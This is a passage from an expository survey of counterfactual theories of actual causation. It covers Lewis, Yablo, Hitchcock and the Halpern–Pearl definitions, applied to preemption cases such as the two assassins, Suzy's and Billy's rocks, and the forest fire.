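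Lewis said that the actual shattering "quasi-depends" on Suzy's throw. He then allowed each step in a causal chain to be either dependence or quasi-dependence. The shattering does not quasi-depend on Billy's throw, because his rock never hit the bottle. Without Suzy, his rock would have broken the bottle, but that process would have included an impact that is missing from the actual case.

The comparison has to cover the whole process, not just its beginning and end. Collins illustrates this with a long line of dominoes in which the last would not have fallen if the second had not. Suppose someone removes most of the dominoes in the middle, knocks over the second, and later pushes the next-to-last by hand so that it topples the last. The second and the last can fall exactly as they did in the full line. But the second's fall does not cause the last one's, because the falls that connected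 them are gone.

The quasi-dependence account gives the right answer in both versions of the assassins' story. The process from Assassin's hand to Victim's death could have happened in the same way if Backup had never been born, and in that case the death would have depended on Assassin. No such process connects Backup to the death, whether Backup went home at ten or gave Victim a slow poison that was still an hour from killing. This fits the ordinary thought that Assassin is the cause because Assassin's poison killed Victim. The account also doesn't need transitivity to handle cases of preemption, since a single step of quasi-dependence can connect Assassin to the death.

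### The major and the sergeant

Lewis abandoned quasi-dependence because of another kind of preemption, which Jonathan Schaffer discovered and called "trumping". In an example that Lewis credits to Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders and advance. They know to obey the superior officer if orders conflict, so Lewis holds that they advance because of the major's order, not the sergeant's.

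Nothing seems to interrupt the sergeant's order. The sergeant shouts, and the soldiers hear and advance, just as they would have if the major had been silent. In that case, their advance would have depended on the sergeant's order. So the actual advance quasi-depends on it, and the theory wrongly counts the sergeant as a cause. The major's order prevents the sergeant's from causing the advance, but it is outside the process that begins with the sergeant.

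One could object that hearing the major may block the sergeant's order somewhere in each soldier's brain, leaving the sergeant's process incomplete after all. Lewis granted that this might happen, but thought his point needed only the possibility that it does not. He also retells an example of Schaffer's that rules out the objection by stipulation. Suppose the laws of magic require what happens at midnight to match the first spell cast the day before. Merlin casts a spell in the morning to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. At midnight the prince becomes a frog, and Merlin's spell, not Morgana's, is the cause. There are no events between either spell and midnight, so Merlin's spell cannot have interrupted a process leading from Morgana's spell to the change.

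How much this matters depends on what we want from a theory of causation. Collins and colleagues suggest that a theory's defender might discount our judgements about trumping, because it is hard to think about such cases without assuming some hidden mechanism. Trumping also has little to do with the original assassin case, since Backup never poisons anyone. But Lewis wanted an analysis of causation in general, including causation by mechanisms that do not exist in our world. He also worried that the soldiers might be a real instance of trumping. If they are, then even in our world, whether a process is causal depends on more than the process and the laws.

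### Influence

Lewis's 2000 theory builds on the fact that Suzy's throw affected when the bottle broke. Paul had proposed in 1998 that one event depends causally on another if, without the second, the first would not have happened or would have happened later. Suzy's throw passes this test because it hastened the shattering, whether or not a later shattering would have been a different event. Lewis saw no reason to favour events that hasten an effect over events that delay it, or to look only at the effect's timing. He therefore considered whether, when and how an event occurs.

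Lewis used the word "alteration" for either a version of an event that differs slightly in its time or manner, or a slightly different event that might have occurred in its place. This way, we don't have to decide whether it is the same event or a different one. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations of the first, none too distant from what actually happened, would have led to a range of alterations of the second, at least some of which differ from each other. In effect, we vary the suspected cause in small ways and see whether the outcome varies with it.

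If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, thrown a little sooner or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference, because his rock would still have arrived too late. The theory also works for the case of the soldiers, who would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whatever the sergeant said, but would still have advanced if only the sergeant had shouted it.

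Varying a cause can reveal an influence that removing it would miss. Collins and colleagues use the example of two signals racing to trigger the same neuron, but rocks also work. Suppose that Suzy's rock disturbs the air and slows Billy's. Without her throw, his rock would have hit the bottle at exactly the moment hers did and broken it in the same way. Removing her throw therefore changes nothing about the shattering, so Paul's proposal would not count her throw as a cause. But if Suzy had thrown slightly earlier, the bottle would have broken slightly earlier, so her throw did influence the shattering.

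The same advantage appears in the version of the assassins' story that defeated the appeal to fragile events. If Assassin had held back, Backup's poison would have killed Victim in the same way at noon. If Assassin had used a double dose or a faster poison, Backup would still have gone home, and Victim would have died sooner. But Victim would have died in the same way if Backup had waited by the other door or brought a different poison. So Assassin's act influenced the death and Backup's readiness did not, at least if we consider only changes like these.

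This result depends on Assassin having some choice about how to poison the coffee. Suppose instead that Assassin and Backup have identical capsules, each with a fixed dose of poison that would dissolve completely long before Victim drinks the coffee. Victim then dies at noon in the same way whether Assassin drops the capsule a minute earlier, uses the other hand or doesn't drop it at all. Assassin's act now has no influence on the death, though it still seems to have caused it.

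Lewis discussed a case with this structure, Harry Frankfurt's story of a neuroscientist who wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read his brain. She sees that Jones will do what she wants without her help, so she does nothing, but otherwise she would have taken control. No change in Jones's initial brain state would have changed what he did. Lewis still thought that this brain state caused Jones's behaviour, so he kept chains in the new theory, in which one event causes another if a series of steps connects them, each a case of influence.

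With the capsule, the middle link in the chain is the situation at half past ten, when the coffee contains poison and Backup has left. Assassin's act influenced that situation, because if Assassin had held back, Backup would have stayed. The situation influenced the death, because Victim would have lived if the coffee had been clean and Backup had left. But nothing Assassin could have done would have led to clean coffee with Backup gone, so Assassin's act does not influence the death directly, even though each step is a case of influence.

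So Lewis still needed transitivity for the kind of case that he had introduced chains to solve, and he still had to say that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. Chains also don't help in every case. Collins, who credits the idea to Jacob Rosen, supposes that Merlin knows only one spell and can cast it only at noon. Then there are no alterations of the spell to consider, and no events between the spell and midnight that could form a chain. Merlin still turned the prince into a frog, but the theory of influence does not count his spell as a cause.

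### Too many causes

The influence account also counts too many things as causes. The dinner that slowed the poison and the rain that delayed the forest fire both qualify, and so, strictly speaking, does a distant planet whose gravity slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis answered that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. He saw that this is not enough when the rocks are nearly identical and arrive almost together, since removing Suzy's throw would then make only a negligible difference too. In that case, he argued, Suzy's throw still has much more influence than Billy's, and we speak as if this large difference in degree were the difference between a cause and a non-cause.

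That may work for planets, but a dinner can have more than a negligible effect on the time of death. Lewis could insist that the dinner is a cause of the death and that we seldom have reason to mention it. This would explain why people leave it out when they list the causes, but not why many would deny that it is one.

Billy's throw is harder for Lewis, who introduced influence partly to exclude it as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Billy had thrown early enough for his rock to arrive first, the bottle would have broken earlier and differently. The sergeant, too, would have had some influence by shouting a different order before the major spoke. Lewis has to say that these alterations are too distant to matter. But if Suzy's rock was only a tenth of a second ahead, Billy's would have arrived first had he thrown two tenths of a second sooner, and throwing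 "a little sooner" is one of the alterations Lewis used to show that Suzy's throw was a cause. We therefore need a reason to count that change for Suzy but not for Billy.

Backup raises the same problem without any race. Backup watched while Assassin poured the poison, and if Backup had knocked the cup to the floor, Victim would have lived. Collins reports a similar example that Schaffer used against Lewis. Just before noon, Morgana silently watches Merlin prepare his only spell, although she could have cast any of a vast range of spells first. Her watching therefore greatly influences what happens at midnight, but does not seem to be a cause of it. Collins finds this example less clear than the one about Merlin's single spell, since one might say that Morgana did help to cause the change by failing to act. One might likewise say that Backup's failure to knock over the cup was a cause of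 the death, but any bystander who saw the poison go in failed in the same way, so this has nothing to do with Backup's being ready to kill.

### Setting the backup aside

Lewis's three theories all keep Backup from interfering with the test. The chain theory tests for dependence after Backup has left, the quasi-dependence theory compares the case with one in which there is no Backup, and the influence theory considers changes to what Assassin did that would not have brought Backup back. Yablo takes a more direct approach in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, proposing that causation requires dependence with the right facts held fixed, which he calls "de facto dependence". If we hold fixed the fact that Backup did not poison the coffee, and suppose that Assassin had not poisoned it either, Victim lives, so the death depends de facto on Assassin's act.

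This does not automatically make Backup's readiness a cause too. To make the death depend on that readiness, we would have to suppose, falsely, that Assassin did not poison the coffee. If we hold fixed what the two assassins actually did, Victim dies whether or not Backup was ready. So requiring the fixed facts to be actual facts gives us a reason to rule out Backup's readiness as a cause, but not Assassin's poisoning of the coffee.

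The requirement is still too weak. Collins shows that if we can hold any fact fixed, everything depends on everything else. Suppose a leaf falls in a distant forest on the day of the murder. Then it is a fact that either the leaf falls and Victim dies, or neither happens. If we hold this fact fixed, Victim would have lived if the leaf had stayed on its tree. Yablo excludes such facts as unnatural but, as Collins notes, does not fully explain what makes a fact natural enough to hold fixed.

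## Dependence under a contingency: the Halpern–Pearl definition

In the four-variable model, we hold fixed that Backup did not poison the drink by keeping B at 0. If we then set A to 0, D is max(0, 0) = 0, and Victim lives. So Victim's death does depend on Assassin's poisoning under a contingency, which is a setting of other variables that we hold fixed while we change the suspected cause.

Several theories of causation build on this idea and differ mainly in which contingencies they allow. Causal models exclude contrived facts like the one about Collins's falling leaf, because in a model we can hold fixed only the values of variables. But some contingencies still give the wrong answer. For example, holding A at 0 makes the death depend on Backup's readiness.

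### Active routes

When we suppose that an event did not happen, we normally let the consequences follow. For example, if Assassin had held back, Backup would have poisoned the drink. In the 2001 paper about Trainee and Supervisor, Hitchcock drew attention to suppositions that block one of these consequences, such as that Assassin held back and Backup still did nothing. Lewis's theories did not use them, because in each counterfactual he supposed a change in only one event.

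Hitchcock defined a route as a series of variables in which each one appears in the equation for the next. Two routes lead from A to D. One is direct, because A appears in the equation for D. The other runs through B, because Backup poisons the drink only if Assassin doesn't. The effects along the two routes cancel out, because without Assassin's poison, Victim would have died from Backup's.

To test each route separately, we hold the intermediate variables on the other routes fixed at their actual values. The route is active if the outcome then depends on the suspected cause. For the direct route from A to D, we hold B at 0. The equation for D becomes D = max(A, 0), so D is 1 if Assassin poisons the drink and 0 otherwise, and the route is active. Hitchcock proposed that one event causes another exactly when an active route connects them in an appropriate model. The only route from Backup's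 readiness to the death runs from R through B to D. Since there are no other routes with variables to hold fixed, the test is just the but-for test, which Backup's readiness fails.

Lewis's chain theory gave the same verdicts, but applying it meant imagining poison vanishing from a cup. Hitchcock thought it odd that such an easy judgement should rest on a strange supposition. Anyone can see that Victim would have lived if neither assassin had acted.

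Because Hitchcock did not use chains, he did not need transitivity either, so he could accept the common-sense verdict that the boulder's fall did not cause the hiker's survival. The boulder threatens the hiker directly and also protects him by making him duck. If we hold his ducking fixed, he survives whether or not the boulder falls. To test the route through his ducking, we would have to hold fixed a variable on the direct route, but there isn't one, and without the boulder he would have survived anyway. Neither route is therefore active, at least in a model with only these three variables.

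### De facto dependence

Yablo (2002), in *De Facto Dependence*, worked with facts instead of variables, so he needed another way to exclude unsuitable ones. An example he takes from Hartry Field shows that an unsuitable fact need not be as contrived as the one about the leaf. Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's chair. Suzy notices it and moves away before it explodes, and a few hours later a doctor finds her healthy. Suppose we hold fixed that her chair exploded. If Billy had not planted the bomb, nothing would have alerted Suzy to the danger, so she would have been hurt. Given the explosion, then, the good medical report depends on Billy's planting the bomb, even though the bomb did not cause the report.

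Yablo argues that the bomb meets only an artificial need. Without it, the report would still have needed other things, such as the doctor's alarm clock going off and Suzy dodging a falling piano. With the bomb, the report needs all of these things and, if the chair is bound to explode, the bomb as well. By contrast, without Assassin's poison, the death would have needed Backup's poison, and Assassin's poison meets that same need. So, on Yablo's account, an effect de facto depends on an event if some fact makes the effect need that event and no equally natural fact shows the need to be artificial.

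Yablo put off the question of what makes one fact more natural than another. Causal modelers face a similar question when they choose their variables, but once they have chosen them, the equations determine which events pass the test.

### The definition of 2005

The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008), which a journal had already published in 2005. It revises a definition the two computer scientists gave in 2001.

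In Halpern and Pearl's notation, M is the model, u is the context, and (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context. Square brackets contain interventions, so (M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0](D = 1) means that Victim would still have died if we had set A to 0. X stands for the variable or variables that represent the candidate cause, x for their actual values, φ for the outcome and ¬φ for its absence. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets conditions AC1, AC2 and AC3.

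AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ

The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.

AC2: We can divide the model's variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find values x′ for X and w′ for W that satisfy both AC2(a) and AC2(b).

AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ

If we set the variables in W to w′ and change the candidate cause to x′, the outcome does not happen. This is the but-for test under a contingency. The values w′ need not be the actual ones.

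AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for actual values

If we leave the candidate cause as it was, the outcome still happens. This must remain true if we impose only part of the contingency, and also if we reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

AC3: No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

This excludes irrelevant additions. If dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing is not a further cause of it.

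Halpern and Pearl think of Z as the process that leads from the cause to the outcome, and of W as everything else. AC2(a) lets us set the variables in W however we like, but AC2(b) rules out contingencies that interfere with the process.

The 2005 definition requires the effect to occur even when we impose only part of the contingency. This requirement came from a counterexample that Hopkins and Pearl found to the 2001 definition. Halpern (2015) retells it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man does not shoot. A third man loads his own gun, shoots and kills a prisoner. Loading the second man's gun did not cause the death, but the 2001 definition counted it as a cause because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. Under the 2005 definition, we can stop the third man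 from shooting without making the second man fire. The prisoner then lives even though the second man's gun is loaded, so AC2(b) fails.

### The verdict on the two assassins

To show that A = 1 caused D = 1, we put B in W and set it to 0, leaving A, R and D in Z. Assassin did poison the drink and Victim did die, so AC1 holds. With A and B both at 0, D is 0, so AC2(a) holds. With A at 1, D is 1 whatever values the other variables take, so AC2(b) holds. A single event has no smaller part that could pass the test instead, so AC3 holds. Assassin's poisoning therefore caused the death. Halpern uses "witness" both for the choice of contingency and changed value for the cause, and for the imagined situation they produce, which here is A = 0, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 0.

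For Backup's readiness to count as a cause, there must be a contingency under which changing R from 1 to 0 prevents the death. Victim dies whenever A is 1, so the contingency must set A to 0.

| Setting | A | R | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and R set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0, R left at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with B put back to its actual value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the death depends on R when A is 0. R still fails the definition, because AC2(b) lets us put B back to its actual value, and then Victim lives even though Backup is ready. Backup's readiness could have killed Victim only if Backup poisoned the drink, which Backup didn't do.

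No contingency makes Backup's readiness a cause, even if we move B into W so that we no longer have to test its actual value separately. If we then hold B at 0, Victim lives even with R at 1, so AC2(b) fails again. If we hold B at 1, Victim dies even with R at 0, so AC2(a) fails.

Halpern and Pearl treat the case of Suzy's and Billy's rocks in the same way. A now represents Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, R Billy's throw, B his rock hitting the bottle while it is still intact, and D the shattering. Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if and only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit it, so the equations are the same as before. Halpern and Pearl add a separate variable for Suzy's throw, but this changes nothing important. The distinction between early and late preemption, which was a serious obstacle for Lewis's chains, therefore makes no difference here.

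On the Halpern–Pearl definition, Suzy's throw can be a cause without affecting when or how the outcome occurs. Suppose that Joe was unable to drink his cocktail from that bottle on Tuesday night. Her throw caused this too, although without it Joe would have missed his drink at the same time and in the same way. The case of the identical capsules, which forced Lewis to combine influence with chains, is no harder, because we hold fixed that Backup's capsule never went into the coffee.

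The definition also avoids some of the surplus causes that came with fragile events and influence. Halpern and Pearl discuss a version of Bennett's fire in which April rain delays it from May to June. They use a variable with three values: no fire, a fire in May, and a fire in June. The rain was not a cause of there being a fire, but was a cause of there being a fire in June. Likewise, the dinner that slowed the poison caused Victim to die at a later hour, but did not cause Victim to die.

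### The forest fire

For the two assassins, it was enough to hold B at its actual value. Halpern and Pearl allowed other values because of symmetric overdetermination, which they illustrated with two arsonists in a dry forest. In Halpern's later version, lightning strikes the forest and an arsonist drops a lit match. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, MD be 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and F be 1 if the forest burns:

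F = max(L, MD)

The fire does not depend on the lightning, even when MD is frozen at its actual value of 1, since F is then 1 whatever L is. So the route from the lightning to the fire is not active, and neither is the route from the match. If these are the only possible causes, then by this test nothing caused the fire.

If we set MD to 0, contrary to fact, F equals L. The fire then depends on the lightning, so AC2(a) holds. With L at 1, the forest burns whether MD is 0 or 1, so AC2(b) holds too. The lightning was therefore a cause of the fire, and by the same reasoning the match was too.

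Lewis would have given the definition little credit for this verdict, since he thought that nobody had a firm opinion about such cases. Yablo tried to explain this indecision by arguing that the facts that make the fire need the lightning are exactly as natural as the facts that make this need look artificial. Both events are therefore causes if a tie in naturalness is good enough, and otherwise neither is.

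Hitchcock offered a weaker version of his test that lets us change variables off the route to non-actual values, provided that every later variable on the route keeps its actual value. Setting MD to 0 leaves the fire burning, so the lightning passes the test. Setting A to 0 changes B from 0 to 1, so Backup's readiness still fails it. He conceded that this version is less intuitive than the original.

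Halpern and Pearl's definition is less strict than Hitchcock's, because it lets a contingency change what happens along the route as long as the outcome still occurs. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine counts the votes. If we take away one vote, the count falls from 2 to 1, but the measure still passes, so Halpern and Pearl can treat the other vote as a cause. Halpern uses this example against a definition of Ned Hall's, which cannot treat that vote as a cause because it requires the count to stay at 2.

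### Freezing only what actually happened

Contingencies that are contrary to fact also produce implausible causes. Halpern reports an example of Jonathan Livengood's in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. With only two candidates, the 2005 definition counts the votes for the winner, but not those for the loser, as causes of the victory. This changes if there is a third candidate, who receives no votes. Under the contingency that 8 of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, the winner has 9 votes, the third candidate 8 and the loser 2. If one of the loser's supporters also switched to the third candidate, the result would be a tie at 9. The victory therefore depends, under this contingency, on that person's vote for the loser, so the definition counts that vote as a cause of the winner's victory.

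Halpern's 2015 version replaces AC2(a) with a stricter condition and keeps AC1 and AC3:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ, where w\* stands for the actual values of W

We may freeze any variables we like, but only at the values they actually had. AC2(b) is then unnecessary, because freezing variables at their actual values while leaving the cause in place changes nothing. Halpern's motivation is that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we appeal to what happened, namely that her rock hit it and Billy's did not.

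The verdict on the assassins is the same and is easier to reach. With B frozen at 0, changing A to 0 saves Victim, so Assassin's poisoning is a cause. If we change R to 0 instead, A is still 1 and Victim dies whatever else we freeze, so Backup's readiness is not a cause by itself. The poisoning and the readiness are not a joint cause either. Changing both A and R to 0 would save Victim, but the poisoning passes the test by itself, so AC3 removes Backup's readiness as irrelevant.

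The verdict on the fire does change. If we freeze either the match or the lightning at 1, the forest burns even without the other. If we change both to 0, there is no fire. Neither event passes the test alone, so AC3 is satisfied, and the lightning and the match are each only part of a single cause.

| Event | But-for test | Active route | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
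| Assassin's poisoning | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Backup's readiness | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lightning, if lightning or match is enough | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Lightning, if the fire needs both | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

It is awkward to deny that the lightning caused the fire while saying that the lightning and the match together did. Halpern replies that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under his definition. He also sees an advantage in the 2015 version, which, unlike the 2005 version, distinguishes a fire that needed both the lightning and the match from one that either could have started alone.

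The 2015 version also separates the backup assassin from cases of symmetric overdetermination, which seems right. We can hold fixed the fact that Backup did not act, whereas in the simple model of the fire, nothing that actually happened distinguishes the lightning from the match. However, the contrast would disappear in a smaller model without a variable such as B.

Halpern regards Hitchcock's active routes as perhaps the closest approach to his own definition, but he does not test one route at a time. Suppose that Assassin orders poison for both Victim's coffee and Victim's cake, that either would kill, and that there is no backup. Victim would have lived without the order, so the order passes the but-for test. But to test the route through the coffee, we have to freeze the poison in the cake, and then Victim dies even without the order. The same happens with the route through the cake.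 Neither route is active, although the order plainly caused the death. Halpern's definition lets us freeze nothing, so the order counts as a cause. Hitchcock's weaker test also handles this case, but only by again allowing non-actual values.

### Why a situation that never arose should matter

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, Assassin is a cause because Victim survives in a situation where Assassin holds back and Backup, though ready, does nothing. This situation never happened, and it would not have happened even if Assassin had held back, because Backup would have stepped in. Why, then, should Victim's survival in it tell us anything about the actual death? Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, complains that the debate has concentrated on how to ignore the backup and has almost never asked why we should care what happens when we do.

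Pearl had made a similar complaint about Lewis's chains. In a passage that Yablo quotes, he justified the but-for test by saying that we want people to watch for occasions when their actions could make a substantial difference. He asked what use the intermediate steps of dependence are once an action no longer makes such a difference. The same question applies to his own contingencies. Assassin could not have saved Victim by holding back, and telling Assassin that Victim would have lived if Backup had held back too is no use.

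Halpern and Pearl mostly defend their definition on the grounds that it is intuitive and handles examples well, and Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation correct. Their defense may give us a reason to use contingencies, but it does not explain why they work.

Yablo's explanation is that taking away Assassin's poisoning also takes away one of the things that made it a cause, namely that Backup left the drink alone. He compares this with a problem about dispositions, which sometimes disappear when we test for them. Suppose a person's weight is the reading a local scale would give, and someone would flee to the moon if we tried to weigh them. A scale there would show much less, but the person still has their ordinary weight on Earth. To find it, we have to ask what the scale would show if they stayed. Similarly, we have to ask what would have happened if Assassin had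 not poisoned the drink and Backup had still left it alone.

This answers the objection that the imaginary situation would not have arisen. We do not normally dismiss a test because what we are testing would have changed in response to it. But the comparison holds only if Backup's inaction is part of what makes Assassin's act a cause, and someone who trusts the but-for test will not accept that.

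Causal models may provide a more direct answer. Halpern and Pearl treat each equation as a distinct mechanism that we could alter without altering the others. The equation for B describes how Backup responds to Assassin, and the equation for D describes what poison does to Victim. Holding B at 0 keeps Backup from poisoning Victim without changing how poison affects Victim. Assassin's poison then determines whether Victim lives or dies. Since Backup's poison was also absent in the actual case, we learn something about a mechanism that was at work there.

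The but-for test cannot isolate this mechanism because it measures the combined result of everything that depends on Assassin's act, including what Backup does. This combined result is what matters to a bodyguard. Hitchcock suggests that our causal judgements sometimes concern the net effect along all routes and sometimes the effect along a single route.

This defence works better for the 2015 definition than for its predecessor. The earlier definition lets us remove the match, but that tests what lightning does in a forest without a burning match, and the actual forest had one. The defence also gives no rule for which mechanisms we may disable. Freezing variables can make a switch count as a cause, even though it only selects one of two routes to the same outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock add a standard of normality to exclude some far-fetched contingencies.

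Beckers starts from the idea that causal claims help us communicate and learn causal models. Suppose our model is the simplest one that fits the evidence, but we are not certain of it. The real causal structure might contain fewer connections and leave more to chance. Beckers therefore considers simplified models, in which we delete the connection from one variable to another and let the second take any value that the deleted influence could have given it. After the deletion, the first variable must have no indirect influence on the second, and every counterfactual dependence that holds in the actual situation must remain. One event is an actual cause of another if the second counterfactually depends on the first in at least one of these simplified models.

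Beckers works through the case of the two rocks, and the same reasoning applies to the assassins. We delete the connection from B to D. If Assassin poisons Victim (A = 1), Victim still dies (D = 1), but if Assassin holds back (A = 0), Victim may now either live (D = 0) or die (D = 1). Assassin's poisoning therefore caused the death.

Backup's readiness was not a cause. To get the same result for it, we would have to keep the connections from R to B and from B to D, and remove Assassin's influence instead. We cannot delete the connection from A to B, because Backup's inaction actually depended on what Assassin did. Deleting only the connection from A to D would not be enough, because A would still influence D through B.

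On this view, we care about dependence without the backup because the true model might be one in which the backup has no influence. If someone tells us that Assassin's poisoning caused the death, we can reject every model in which no causal path leads from the poisoning to the death. Beckers says that this vindicates the idea that causation is counterfactual dependence, although it requires "a very broad interpretation of possibility".

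This is the only answer here that gives claims about actual causation a practical purpose. But it works best for people who are unsure of the causal structure. We know by stipulation that Backup's poison would have killed Victim, and we are no less confident that Assassin caused the death. Perhaps we keep using a concept that we need when we are uncertain, even when we know the whole story. That would explain why we have the concept, but a sceptic like Northcott could accept this and still deny that the concept picks out a causal relation. Beckers also defends his definition by its verdicts on standard examples, which almost always agree with those of his 2021 definition.

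### Backups that might fail

So far we have assumed that Backup and the poison are completely reliable. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn 2016) extends the definition to cases that involve chance. In outline, the test is whether the candidate cause makes the outcome more probable under a suitable contingency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Assassin's poison kills with probability 0.6. Backup has a poison that always kills, and would use it with probability 0.9 if Assassin held back. Victim then dies with probability 0.6 if Assassin acts and 0.9 if Assassin does not, so the poisoning makes death less probable. But if Assassin acts, Backup does nothing and Victim dies, Assassin still seems to have caused the death. With B held at 0, the poisoning raises the probability of death from 0 to 0.6. If we set A to 0, Backup's readiness raises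 the probability from 0 to 0.9, but the probability falls back to 0 when we return B to its actual value of 0.

Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we can often model an unreliable backup without probabilities by including unknown factors in the background conditions. Suppose Backup's nerve depends on how much Backup slept the night before, which we don't know. If Backup would have lost nerve, the death depends on Assassin in the ordinary way, and if Backup would have gone through with it, the death depends on Assassin with B held at 0. So we can conclude that Assassin caused the death without knowing what Backup would have done. Fenton-Glynn's extension is for cases in which no hidden fact settles what the backup would have done, and he thinks it is worth having because so many accepted scientific theories are probabilistic.

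## How the verdict depends on the variables in the model

Both Halpern–Pearl definitions count Assassin but not Backup as a cause of Victim's death only if the model includes the variable B, which represents whether Backup poisons the drink. A modeller could leave B out. Halpern and Pearl define causation relative to a model, so an event can be a cause in one model of a story and not in another.

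### Three models of one story

The smallest useful model has only two variables, A for Assassin's poisoning and D for Victim's death. Backup's readiness is then part of the context, and the equation for the death is D = max(A, u₂), where u₂ is the outside factor that makes Backup ready. In the story u₂ is 1, so D is 1 whatever Assassin does. The model has no other variable to hold fixed, so no contingency can make the death depend on the poisoning, and the death therefore has no cause in this model.

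Now add R, Backup's readiness. To get the equation for D, we replace B in D = max(A, B) with (1 − A) × R. If A is 1, D is 1, and if A is 0, D equals R. This simplifies to

D = max(A, R)

This equation is the same as the one for a fire that either lightning or a match could have started, so the verdicts are the same. Assassin's poisoning and Backup's readiness each caused the death under the 2005 definition, but form a single joint cause under the 2015 definition. Either way, the model makes a clear case of preemption look like symmetric overdetermination.

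Adding B gives the usual four-variable model.

| Variables | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | Nothing in the model is a cause | Nothing in the model is a cause |
| A, R, D | The poisoning and the readiness are each a cause | The poisoning and the readiness are one joint cause |
| A, R, B, D | Only the poisoning is a cause | Only the poisoning is a cause |

The four-variable model makes the same predictions about whether Victim dies as the model without B. In both, Victim lives only if A and R are both 0. The four-variable model also records, with B = 0, that Backup never poisoned the drink. Both definitions depend on this record, because they let us hold B at its actual value of 0. R can't replace B, because R is 1 whether or not Backup goes on to poison the drink.

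### Whose rock hits the bottle

The rock case works in the same way. Let ST and BT represent whether Suzy and Billy throw, and BS whether the bottle shatters. With only these variables, BS = max(ST, BT), and the two throws play identical roles. We need two more variables, SH for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and BH for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact:

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

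BS = max(SH, BH)

Both throw, but only Suzy's rock hits the bottle, so SH is 1 and BH is 0. If we freeze BH at 0, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause, for the same reason that Backup's readiness doesn't. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) point out that the three-variable model can't distinguish this story from one in which the rocks hit together. They conclude that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause. Lawyers look for the same kind of evidence to show which of two gunmen killed someone, which might be that the bullet entered from the left.

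How we define that variable also matters. Suppose we replaced B with a variable that is 1 if the poison in the cup is Assassin's and 0 if it is Backup's. This variable has no value for a clean cup. Victim dies whichever value it takes, so no contingency makes the death depend on Assassin. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a single variable for whose rock hits fails in the same way, because it leaves out the possibilities that both rocks hit and that neither does.

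Ned Hall complained in 2007 that accounts based on structural equations misrepresent late preemption, and the five-variable model does contain an inaccuracy. In its equation for BH, Suzy's hit directly keeps Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle, whereas in the story the shattering does that. The model therefore represents late preemption as if it were early preemption, in which something other than the effect stops the backup. We can't fix this by putting BS into the equation for BH, because BS already depends on BH, and each would then determine the other.

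The remedy is to use separate variables for the state of the bottle at different times, as Halpern and Pearl did in an alternative model. Let BS₁ be 1 if the bottle is broken just after Suzy's rock arrives, and BS₂ be 1 if it is broken a moment later, when Billy's would have hit it:

BS₁ = SH

BH = min(BT, 1 − BS₁)

BS₂ = max(BS₁, BH)

Now the shattering keeps Billy's rock from hitting the bottle, as it should. When BH is held at 0, BS₂ still depends on Suzy's throw, and Billy's throw still doesn't count as a cause. The complaint is a fair criticism of the simpler model, but it doesn't change the verdict.

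### Choosing variables to fit the verdict

In both cases, a simple model gave the wrong answer and adding a variable corrected it. This looks suspicious, because if our only reason for including B is that we already think Assassin caused the death, then getting that result doesn't support the definition.

Once we have chosen a model's variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but the choice of variables is partly up to us. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgements of actual causation are therefore partly subjective. After a traffic accident, an engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the nearby pub and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup, and different variables can accommodate each answer. Halpern and Hitchcock concede more here than they do to the separate charge that causal models already contain causal information, which they answer by pointing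 out that the equations don't list actual causes.

The suspicion has little force against B. In the story, Backup would have poisoned the drink but didn't, so anyone describing what happened has a reason to include B. Northcott could accept the four-variable model and still deny that Assassin caused the death.

Other extra variables are harder to justify. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) discusses Brad Weslake's example of a lamp controlled by three switches. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the others are at −1, so the first seems irrelevant. But if we move the second to 1, then moving the first to 0 turns the lamp off, because all three positions differ. The 2005 definition therefore counts the first switch's position as a cause of the lamp's being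 on.

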